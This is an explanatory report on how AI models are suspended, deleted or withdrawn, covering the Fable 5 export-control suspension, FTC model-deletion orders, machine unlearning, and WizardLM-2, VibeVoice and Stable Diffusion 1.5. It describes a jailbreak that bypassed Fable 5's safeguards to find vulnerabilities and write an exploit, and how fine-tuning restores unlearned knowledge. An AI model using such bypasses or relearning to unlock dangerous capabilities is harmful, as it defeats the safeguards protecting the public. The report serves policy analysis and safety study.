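### How much capability the suspension removed

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

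Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could produce the same results. Many found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these tests are right, the reported bypass added almost no risk, and the suspension removed almost none of the capability that Amazon had reported. Somebody who wanted the same results on 13 June could have used Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout, or Kimi K2.7. No order to Anthropic could retrieve Kimi K2.7's published weights.

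The suspension may have removed a larger risk that nobody had yet observed. Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. A "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, could have given the public access to those abilities. Nobody had reported one by 30 June, and the shutdown prevented anyone from finding and using one for about 18 days. The benefit depends on how likely such a discovery was, and neither side published an estimate.

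Legitimate users certainly lost useful capabilities. Semick had found Fable 5 far better than competing models at some long reasoning tasks, and Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Unless someone was close to finding a serious bypass, the suspension probably hurt defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic had strong incentives to reach its conclusion, since it wanted its product back and had confidentially filed to list its shares. Its account gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, which matter because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries is a poor substitute for one that finds it every time. Testers who already know where a flaw is can also easily make a weak model look good.

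Some outside experts support Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic gave her the report, but the judgement was her own. She thought the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position. These opinions strengthen Anthropic's argument, but they don't replace an independent repeat of its tests.

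### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports that an unnamed White House official told Politico the National Security Agency (NSA) had reviewed Amazon's findings and considered them sufficient evidence of a serious vulnerability. The agency's reasoning is not public.

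Semafor reported that officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter. If the suspicion was correct, shutting down the model would have stopped further use but could not have taken back anything the group had already learned.

Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. The Spokesman-Review reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly ended that company's access, but the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA were already pressing for export controls. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld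 the company's name.

This history helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is of little use to Mythos 5 partners, who already have a version with fewer safeguards. Officials had a separate reason to worry about who the partners were. Reviewing the partner list would have addressed that worry more directly than banning all foreigners.

The two sides disagree about what happened on the day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Another official said officials had begged the company for hours. People close to Anthropic said it was given a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Most of these accounts come from anonymous people with a stake in the dispute. Both sides agree that Anthropic considered the bypass too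 narrow to justify a shutdown and left the model online until the order arrived.

The government had a reasonable case even if Amazon's results were trivial. The bypass appeared within days of release, and only safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find universal jailbreaks. But that reasoning would rule out releasing any model of this strength, since no developer knows how to build safeguards that nobody can bypass. The government may have partly accepted this consequence, since an official told Axios that future models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

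### The terms of return

Early press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, but the officials settled for much less. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small automated system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but that figure does not predict how well Fable 5 will resist other techniques.

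Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to refuse some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a user who gets slightly past the classifier should still reach only harmless material. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique reached only material within this margin. The new classifier refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic promised to reduce these errors. Some users also complained that the restored model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, whose publisher discloses a tie to Amazon's board.

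When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's users receive a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities, so a person using Amazon's technique may still get much the same help. The classifier shows that Anthropic can close a gap quickly, but these results suggest it does little to hinder an attacker.

Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong". This is the most important independent assessment, because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the controls and had no obvious reason to flatter the company. If Anthropic's report is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards that had supposedly made the suspension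 necessary. But Anthropic published it on the day it regained permission to sell the model, and a summary by the company being tested is weaker evidence than CAISI's own findings would be.

Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

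President Trump's executive order set up only voluntary testing, but that testing was starting to work like a licence. Four weeks after he signed the order, Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. One official accused Anthropic of ignoring the testing scheme, although the order had given officials 60 days to design it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI also had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

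### Four criteria for judging a bypass

The parties had argued about the seriousness of a jailbreak without an agreed way to measure it. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting one. Its June proposal would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
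- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily somebody can obtain the technique.

Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right, and low on breadth if the technique unlocked only one kind of behaviour. It might score higher on the other two criteria, which concern how soon a jailbreak could cause harm. Anthropic's proposal doesn't assign weights to the criteria, but capability gain probably has to count for more than the others, because a jailbreak that is easy to find and use but gives people nothing new is hardly an emergency.

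It also sets no score at which a company should withdraw a model. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately, but it does not promise a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues would want the company to agree in advance on a threshold for one.

The scale's first criterion, capability gain, also reflects Anthropic's side of the argument. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two ways of deciding which models to control. An incremental-risk approach considers what a model adds to the tools an adversary already has, while a capability-based approach restricts any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. Capability gain measures only incremental risk, so the same jailbreak would score lower as open models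 caught up.

Hoefer sees a serious case for both positions. Restricting capabilities that are available everywhere burdens American companies and does little to keep those capabilities from adversaries. But a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late, since it cannot take back a capability that has spread. The second argument is much stronger for published weights than for a hosted model like Fable 5, which went offline about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent.

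### An export rule used as a recall power

An ordinary export control stops a company from sending more goods abroad but leaves earlier shipments where they are. Lutnick's letter worked as a recall because it applied such a control to a hosted model, which ended existing use as well. The legal theory depends on treating every answer to a foreign user as an export, so that each new question needs a licence, even from a customer who has already paid.

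The letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to chipmakers about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. The department also relied on a power over emerging technologies that Congress granted in 2018 and that, according to an export control expert, it had never used.

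Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order's legal basis doubtful. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, but a Fable 5 user receives answers without ever seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. The department has said in past guidance that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department also cited a provision about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but applied its order to foreigners from every country.

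The government could reply that a model's answers can leak the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But engineers can similarly reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished version, and the rules on deemed exports still exclude finished programs. Harvard Law Review therefore doubts that the mere possibility of distillation makes access to a model a release.

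A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably made the case much less urgent. The power behind the order is also limited. The export rules exempt widely disseminated software, so they would probably give the department little control over open weights, and they could not apply at all to a download of Kimi K2.7 in China.

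Critics objected at least as much to the procedure. Hoefer points out that CAISI already evaluates the most advanced models, but there is no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, compared the bypass to a speeding offence for which Fable 5 received "the death penalty". Experts who signed the open letter with him argued that security research should improve products instead of getting them banned. Their concern has some merit, since companies may look less hard for flaws, or report fewer, if one report can shut down a product.

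In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a law with a transparent and fair process. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties.

The order also cut off allied governments, some of which already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. That same month, the administration had directed its security agencies to ensure that no vendor could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Washington then made Anthropic do this to America's allies. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". A government that fears this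 has reason to prefer open-weight models, although nobody can recall those if they prove dangerous.

### The European route

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, so the Commission could not yet use it when Anthropic shut down Fable 5.

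The Commission can approach a withdrawal in stages:

1. It requests documents and information under Article 91, stating its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. It evaluates the model under Article 92.
3. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.
4. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the matter.
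5. Otherwise the Commission may require compliance with the Act, measures to reduce the risk, or a restriction, withdrawal or recall.

Under this procedure, Anthropic could have offered its new classifier as a binding commitment before losing access to the market, and the government could have learned how Fable 5 compared with weaker models before the shutdown. The American route was faster, and speed would matter greatly if attackers were already using a dangerous bypass.

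The European rules are less strict than these stages suggest. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the dialogue is optional. The Commission needs "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can demand measures to reduce a risk, but the clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The EU has therefore published who decides and how, but, like the United States, it has not said how dangerous a model must be before it must be withdrawn.

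A European order would probably leave a model available elsewhere, because it would apply to the EU market and not to users' nationality. A provider could comply by blocking customers in the EU, which is much easier than checking every user's citizenship.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 93. The article did not yet apply when the Commission opened its investigation of Grok in January 2026, and the Commission used the Digital Services Act instead.

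## Everalbum and later orders: deleting a trained model

Claude Fable 5 could return because Anthropic still had its weights. A regulator that wants to prevent such a return can order the company to destroy the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has issued such orders several times, mostly to companies that trained models on data they had wrongly obtained or used. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up profits gained through wrongdoing.

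Each photo used to train a face recognition model adjusts the model's weights a little. The finished model no longer needs the photos, so deleting them leaves its abilities intact. A company that has to delete only the data can therefore keep selling the model. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a complete deletion must also include the algorithms that took in the data. Meta left this gap when it voluntarily deleted face templates but kept its recognition software.

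The FTC first used the remedy in 2019, according to the legal study *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. In settlements that same year, it let Facebook, Google and YouTube keep technology that had benefited from unlawful practices. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, voted against those settlements. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), he welcomed the Everalbum order as "an important course correction" because it made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

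### What Everalbum did

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and organising photos that about 12 million people installed. The account below comes from the FTC's *Complaint*. Everalbum settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. The company switched face recognition on for all mobile app users and gave them no way to turn it off. In May 2018 it began asking for permission in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union, but it did not ask users elsewhere until April 2019. In the meantime, a help page implied that face recognition ran only if the user had enabled it. About 300,000 people answered the request for permission, and roughly a quarter refused.

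Everalbum also used the photos to develop its own face recognition technology. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to make four training sets, each used to develop a version of the technology. It tested and discarded the first two versions and submitted the third to NIST for accuracy testing. It used the fourth in the app and in the products of Paravision, its brand for business customers, who used face recognition for security, access control and payments.

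For the fourth set, Everalbum took faces only from users who had agreed to face recognition in the app. But the request they agreed to mentioned only automatic albums of them and their friends, not that their photos would help build a product for other companies.

The FTC's other charge was that Everalbum kept the photos and videos of users who deactivated their accounts, after telling users that deactivation would delete them. About 36,000 users had deactivated their accounts since January 2017, and until at least October 2019 Everalbum kept all of their files indefinitely. It left deactivated accounts out of its training sets, so this was a separate wrong from the training.

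### What the order required

The FTC proposed its order in January 2021 and issued it without changes that May. The text, in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, set three deadlines:

- Within 30 days, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, it had to delete all "face embeddings", or face templates, that it had made without the user's express consent.
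- Also within 90 days, it had to delete any "Affected Work Product", which meant models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users.

Because the third requirement includes the words "in part", Everalbum would have to delete a model trained on a few Ever photos and millions of public ones, just like a model trained on Ever photos alone. Unlike the requirement on face embeddings, it has no exception for consent. Everalbum therefore could not keep the fourth version of its technology on the grounds that the users whose photos trained it had switched face recognition on.

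For each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement under penalty of perjury. A year later, it had to submit a full compliance report, also under oath. The FTC could demand records with ten days' notice, interview staff who agreed, and pose as a customer to see what the company was selling. The order runs for at least 20 years.

Everalbum could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. It then had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and confirm the deletion within 30 days after the duty to preserve it ended. This is a sensible answer to the conflict between destroying a model and preserving it for investigators, because it allows a delay for a stated reason and keeps that delay from becoming permanent.

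Everalbum paid no fine. In a letter about the case, the FTC (2021) explained that the law did not allow it to seek civil penalties for a first offence of this kind. Having to delete the models was therefore the main consequence for the company.

### What changed in later cases

WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo marketed a weight management service to children as young as eight and collected their health information without proper parental consent. In a March 2022 settlement, the companies agreed to pay a $1.5 million fine, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from them, according to the Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* reports that the FTC had not previously required the destruction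 of algorithms under the federal law on children's online privacy.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a broader order in December 2023, and a federal court entered it the following February. The FTC had charged Rite Aid with using facial recognition unfairly, whereas the Everalbum case was about broken promises to users. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops or online stores for five years, which prevents it from replacing the old system with another during that time. The order also gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had used with the system and any models derived from them.

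Rite Aid was bankrupt when it signed the order. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but the order treats the FTC's case as regulatory enforcement, which the freeze does not cover. A regulator can therefore pursue deletion while a company is selling its assets, as Character.AI was doing in late 2026.

The FTC has since become less willing to use the remedy. In late March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, over nearly three million user photos. OkCupid had violated its own privacy policy in 2014 by giving the photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai. The settlement required no payment or deletion. The New Republic's *Trump's FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* quotes former FTC official Douglas Farrar, who objected that Clarifai could keep the models it had trained on the photos.

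Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos anyway, and on 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, so political pressure probably did more than the settlement to bring about the deletions. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, according to *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*. The photos were 12 years old by then, and the company may already have earned all it could from the models.

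On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that no remedy had been ruled out but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the government also told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. The agency has already cancelled one, against the AI writing service Rytr, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. That order restricted what Rytr could offer and did not concern deleting a model, but a company under a deletion order could also try to argue that its order burdens AI innovation.

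### Who checks that a model is gone

In the Everalbum case, the main evidence of deletion is the company's own statement. The company, by then renamed Paravision, submitted its compliance report in May 2022, and the FTC made it public at a privacy group's request. Most of the document consists of forms in which employees acknowledge receiving the order. Paravision addressed deletion in one sentence, stating that it had sent the FTC the required confirmations on time. The report does not give the number of models or the method of deletion, and it describes no inspection by the FTC or anyone else.

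A sworn statement still provides some assurance. The chief executive signed the report under penalty of perjury, and breaching the order could have led to fines, which the original offence did not. A large company would also struggle to use a forbidden model for years without some employee finding out. But a single engineer could secretly keep a copy on a disk, and the chief executive would then have sworn in good faith to something false.

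Outside testing could help only a little. Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model was trained on a particular photo, because models tend to give more confident outputs on their training data. Such a test might reveal that a product still on sale used a model trained on Ever's photos. It could not detect an old model file in storage, and the tester would need some of the original photos, which the company was deleting.

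Backups are a likely place for a forgotten copy. The order covers "any" affected model, which includes backups, but it gives no instructions for finding them. Everalbum had warned users in its privacy policy that backed-up versions of their information might survive deletion. A model can also survive in a backup, particularly if a company automatically copies its servers.

Models derived from a deleted one are harder to classify. If Paravision had fine-tuned the fourth version of its technology on new photos, the resulting model would still have been developed partly from Ever users' photos, and the order would cover it. It is less clear whether the order would cover a new model trained on labels that the old model had assigned to new photos. The new model never processes the original photos, but it reproduces some of what the old one learned from them. Rite Aid's order covers models "derived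 in whole or in part" from the photos, which fits this case somewhat better.

The largest gap in the Everalbum order was that it did not require the company to contact customers who might have the software on their own machines. It bound the company, its staff and anyone acting with them who knew about the order. In *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service*, Paravision promised not to train any more models on Ever's data but did not mention models that customers already had. If some customers did hold copies, the order withdrew the model but did not recall those copies.

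Rite Aid's order includes a form of recall. The company had 60 days to identify the third parties that had received the photos or models, instruct them to delete everything and demand written confirmation. But it did not have to contact government bodies, so any police force that had received images could keep them. A third party could also ignore the instruction, since Rite Aid had no power to force anyone to confirm deletion.

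Even complete deletion would have done Paravision little harm. It had released a new recognition model in September 2020, four months before the FTC proposed its order, and said that this model used no data from Ever's users, according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*. In its compliance report, the company claimed to rank among the best in NIST's tests. It said it now trained on public datasets, photos of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers who had to obtain consent. Paravision lost the old weights but kept its engineers, its methods and the customers it had gained while using those weights.

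### Whether deletion is proportionate

Supporters of deleting models argue that a company should not profit from data it had no right to use. If the worst penalty is having to delete the data, a company gains by training on them without permission, because it can keep using the model after the data are gone. A fine removes this incentive only if it exceeds the model's value, and the FTC often cannot impose one for a first offence. Deleting the model also protects competitors who paid for their data or asked permission.

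Opponents of model deletion point to cases in which the improperly obtained data are a tiny part of the training data. Soon after the Everalbum settlement, the law firm Skadden (2021) asked whether a company should be able to keep models that do not contain the data. The question matters far more for a large language model, which learns from a huge number of documents by different authors. CyberScoop described how the FTC could order the deletion of such a model if the developer had trained it on improperly obtained data. Under the "in part" wording of the Everalbum order, one unlawfully collected set of documents would be enough to require deletion of the entire model. Customers who had done nothing wrong would also lose the model, and some might depend on it as users depended on GPT-4o.

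The remedy's severity may weaken it as a deterrent, because a regulator will hesitate to destroy a product that millions of people use, and large companies know this. The firms that have had to delete models so far were mostly small AI developers, or businesses like Rite Aid for which AI was a sideline.

The case for deletion is strongest when the unlawful data made a real difference to the model and the company can replace the model without much harm to others. Both seem to have been roughly true of Everalbum. For a widely used model with a small share of unlawful training data, a regulator could instead let the company keep the old version running for a fixed period while it trains a clean one, then require it to destroy the old one. The cost of retraining would still penalize the company, and its customers would have time to move to the new version.

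### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning could be a cheaper alternative to deleting a trained model. It is meant to remove the effect of particular material without retraining the model from scratch. If it worked reliably, a regulator could order a company to remove the effect of one person's photos, or knowledge of one dangerous subject, and keep the rest of the model.

Researchers usually consider unlearning successful if the altered model behaves much like a second model trained in exactly the same way but without the removed material. The similarity should hold both on that material and on everything else. A face recognition model that had unlearned someone's photos might still recognise that person, because it has learned general features of faces, but it should do so no better than it recognises people whose photos it was never trained on. The full comparison requires the retraining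 that unlearning is meant to avoid, so researchers mostly make it on small models.

Removing specific knowledge from a model is difficult because the model does not store each fact in a separate place that an engineer can erase. Many methods train the model to answer badly on the unwanted subject, or disrupt its internal processing when the subject comes up. Either can make the model appear to lack the knowledge while much of it remains in the weights. Researchers check for this by training the model a little further and seeing whether the knowledge returns.

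Unlearning usually leaves the information in a model's weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, published in 2024, Deeb and Roger found that further training recovered 88% of the accuracy a model had before unlearning. They measured this on facts that the further training had not included and that the model could not have guessed from it, so the model must have kept these facts through unlearning.

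Later results are no more encouraging. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests leading unlearning methods against a range of attacks and reports that fine-tuning can undo the unlearning within 16 steps, where a step is one small update of the weights. Training a language model from scratch takes many thousands of steps, so restoring the knowledge takes very little computation by comparison.

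Another 2025 paper, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by Lee, Foote and colleagues, casts doubt on how successful unlearning is defined. They trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, which is as close to the usual goal as a method can get. A little fine-tuning still brought the removed abilities back. Two models can therefore behave alike while one retains far more of the unwanted knowledge.

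Unlearning may still work fairly well as a safeguard on a hosted model if the provider does not let customers fine-tune it. It is much weaker on an open-weight model. It is also a poor substitute for a deletion order, because the company under the order holds the weights and could restore what it was supposed to remove.

Lee, Foote and colleagues found a more durable method. They damaged the weights of the unlearned model with random noise, then trained the damaged copy to reproduce the unlearned model's answers. At the method's strongest setting, on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. But the method used 60–80% of the computing power needed for full retraining. If the same proportion held for a large commercial model, a company under a deletion order would save at most 40% of that computing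 power, and the regulator would still have to trust that the method had worked.

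## WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice: open weights withdrawn by their publisher

Everalbum still held the models it had to delete, but Microsoft gave up control of two models when it published their weights. It released WizardLM-2, a language model, in April 2024 and removed it within hours. It released VibeVoice, a speech model, in August 2025 and removed the larger version after nine days. Other people's copies of both were still online in 2026.

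### WizardLM-2

The WizardLM team at Microsoft announced three models on 15 April 2024. It published the weights of two, WizardLM-2 8x22B and WizardLM-2 7B, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The 8x22B model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The team planned to add the third, WizardLM-2 70B, within days.

A few hours later it took the weights down. The WizardLM team told Hugging Face users that it had not released a model for months and had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which was now required for all new models. Toxicity tests measure how often a model produces insults, threats and similar text. The team promised to finish the test and release the model again as soon as possible. It also made its older models private, which threatened to break other people's demos, since users had been downloading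 those models more than 100,000 times a month.

By then several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment. The team had released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute them, so the re-uploads were permitted. WizardLM-2 70B stayed under Microsoft's control because the team had not uploaded it yet.

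Commercial hosts also offered the withdrawn model. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, kept it available under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and asked the testing firm Vijil to do the toxicity testing that Microsoft had not done. In OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the model scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for Mixtral 8x22B before Microsoft's fine-tuning. OctoAI also reported 92.93 for an older Mixtral model tuned for conversation, but this must be a mistake, because that model passed at least 95.4% of the prompts in every category. Its category scores average about 98.5, so WizardLM-2 did roughly as well as the older model.

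OctoAI wanted customers for the model, and toxicity tests don't measure whether a model will help with hacking or weapons. Still, the results suggest that Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had missed a procedure, not because it knew of a danger. In terms of toxicity, the copies added no risk beyond the original Mixtral, which remained available.

The official version apparently never returned. The team's WizardLM account on Hugging Face listed no public models in June 2026. The main re-upload, *WizardLM 2 8x22B* by the user alpindale, was still online in July 2026, more than two years after the removal, and people had downloaded it 9,808 times in the previous month. The hosting company Featherless was also still running its copy, *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024), for customers in May 2026.

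### VibeVoice

VibeVoice turns a written script into a spoken conversation of up to 90 minutes between as many as four speakers. It can imitate a person's voice from a recording supplied by the user. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025 and added the weights of a larger version, VibeVoice-Large, the next day. The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model* reports that Microsoft intended the model only for research, and that each audio file carried an audible notice and a digital watermark identifying it as AI-generated.

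On 4 September Microsoft deleted VibeVoice-Large from Hugging Face and took down the project's page on GitHub, according to a developer who had saved the code and published it as *VibeVoice* (2025). The page came back the next day without the code. In a notice, Microsoft wrote that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft did not describe the misuse. Its documentation had ruled out faking voices in live calls and imitating people without their recorded consent.

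Microsoft announced a suspension but could hardly meet its own condition for ending it, because nothing it did to its page could stop people who already had the weights and the code. The condition was still in place in December 2025, according to a copy of the page kept by ivanrdg as *VibeVoice*. By May 2026 Microsoft had dropped it. The notice in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) then said that the company had removed the text-to-speech code and did not mention restoring it. In the project's documentation, mirrored as *VibeVoice-TTS*, the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse" had replaced the installation instructions.

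Microsoft withdrew only part of VibeVoice and later added to the rest:

| Part | Microsoft's own pages in 2026 | Copies elsewhere in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech code | Removed | Backups on GitHub and on PyPI, a download site for Python software |
| VibeVoice-Large weights | Removed | Several on Hugging Face, some of them compressed |
| VibeVoice-1.5B weights | Available | Mirrored on Hugging Face |
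| Realtime speech model | Available since December 2025 | Mirrored on Hugging Face |
| Speech recognition model | Available since January 2026 | Mirrored on Hugging Face |

The weights in Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* could still be downloaded in August 2026. They are of little use without the code, but anybody can combine them with a backup of it. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror made for the company's own software, combines the two and supports voice cloning with both the smaller and the larger model. A determined user would therefore need perhaps an evening to get around the removal of the code.

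AEmotion Studio also claims that Microsoft's safeguards are part of the weights and that its mirror preserves them. This can't be true of every safeguard. Microsoft's documentation lists one that logs users' requests to detect abuse, and a file of weights on someone's own computer cannot send those requests to Microsoft.

With the realtime model, Microsoft instead withheld the component needed to create new voices. Users choose from prepared voices and must contact the company if they want another. Withholding a component before release should work better than removing it later, because users never receive it.

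In August 2026 it was easy to run VibeVoice-Large again. Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* adapts the model to Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library, gives short examples of generating speech and cloning a voice, and repeats Microsoft's list of out-of-scope uses. Even if every copy had disappeared, people could have used substitutes such as Chatterbox, an open model from Resemble AI that The Decoder describes as able to generate expressive voices on a home computer.

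### From LAION-5B to Stable Diffusion 1.5

A withdrawn dataset can also persist in models trained on it. LAION-5B is a collection of more than five billion captioned images, which its publisher, LAION, distributed as links. In December 2023, Stanford University researchers reported finding child sexual abuse material in it (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). They compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material and analysed the images themselves. They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media.

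LAION immediately took LAION-5B and a related dataset offline "to ensure they are safe before republishing them". It published a cleaned version of LAION-5B about eight months later, so this suspension, unlike Microsoft's two, ended in a return. But people who had downloaded the old version still had it. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) points out that they possessed links to abuse material. This gave them a strong legal reason to delete the dataset, which holders of WizardLM-2 did not have.

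Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it, just as deleting Ever's photos would have left Everalbum's models intact. One of these models was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator made by Runway with funding from Stability AI. The Stanford researchers called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. David Thiel, who wrote the report, told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", especially versions that people often used to make abusive images and that had no safeguards against this.

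Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in late August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Critics, including contributors to IEEE Spectrum, had been pressing the companies involved, but Runway's statement doesn't show how much they influenced the decision. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down* on Hugging Face, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others to use another version.

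### How a model outlasts its official page

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was available for well over a year, VibeVoice-Large for nine days and WizardLM-2 for a few hours. The difference hardly mattered to whether they survived, because copying happens quickly and each stage makes the next easier:

1. Someone downloads the weights. As with DeepNude, the copy keeps working after the withdrawal, and one is enough to start the process.
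2. Holders upload the model again. These mirrors belong to different accounts, so removing one leaves the others in place. People also make copies of copies.
3. Others compress it. In compression by quantization, software stores each weight with less precision, which shrinks the file at some cost in quality. The files of VibeVoice-Large take up 17.6 GB, but according to AEmotion Studio the model can run in about 8 GB of memory after compression, which many home graphics cards have.
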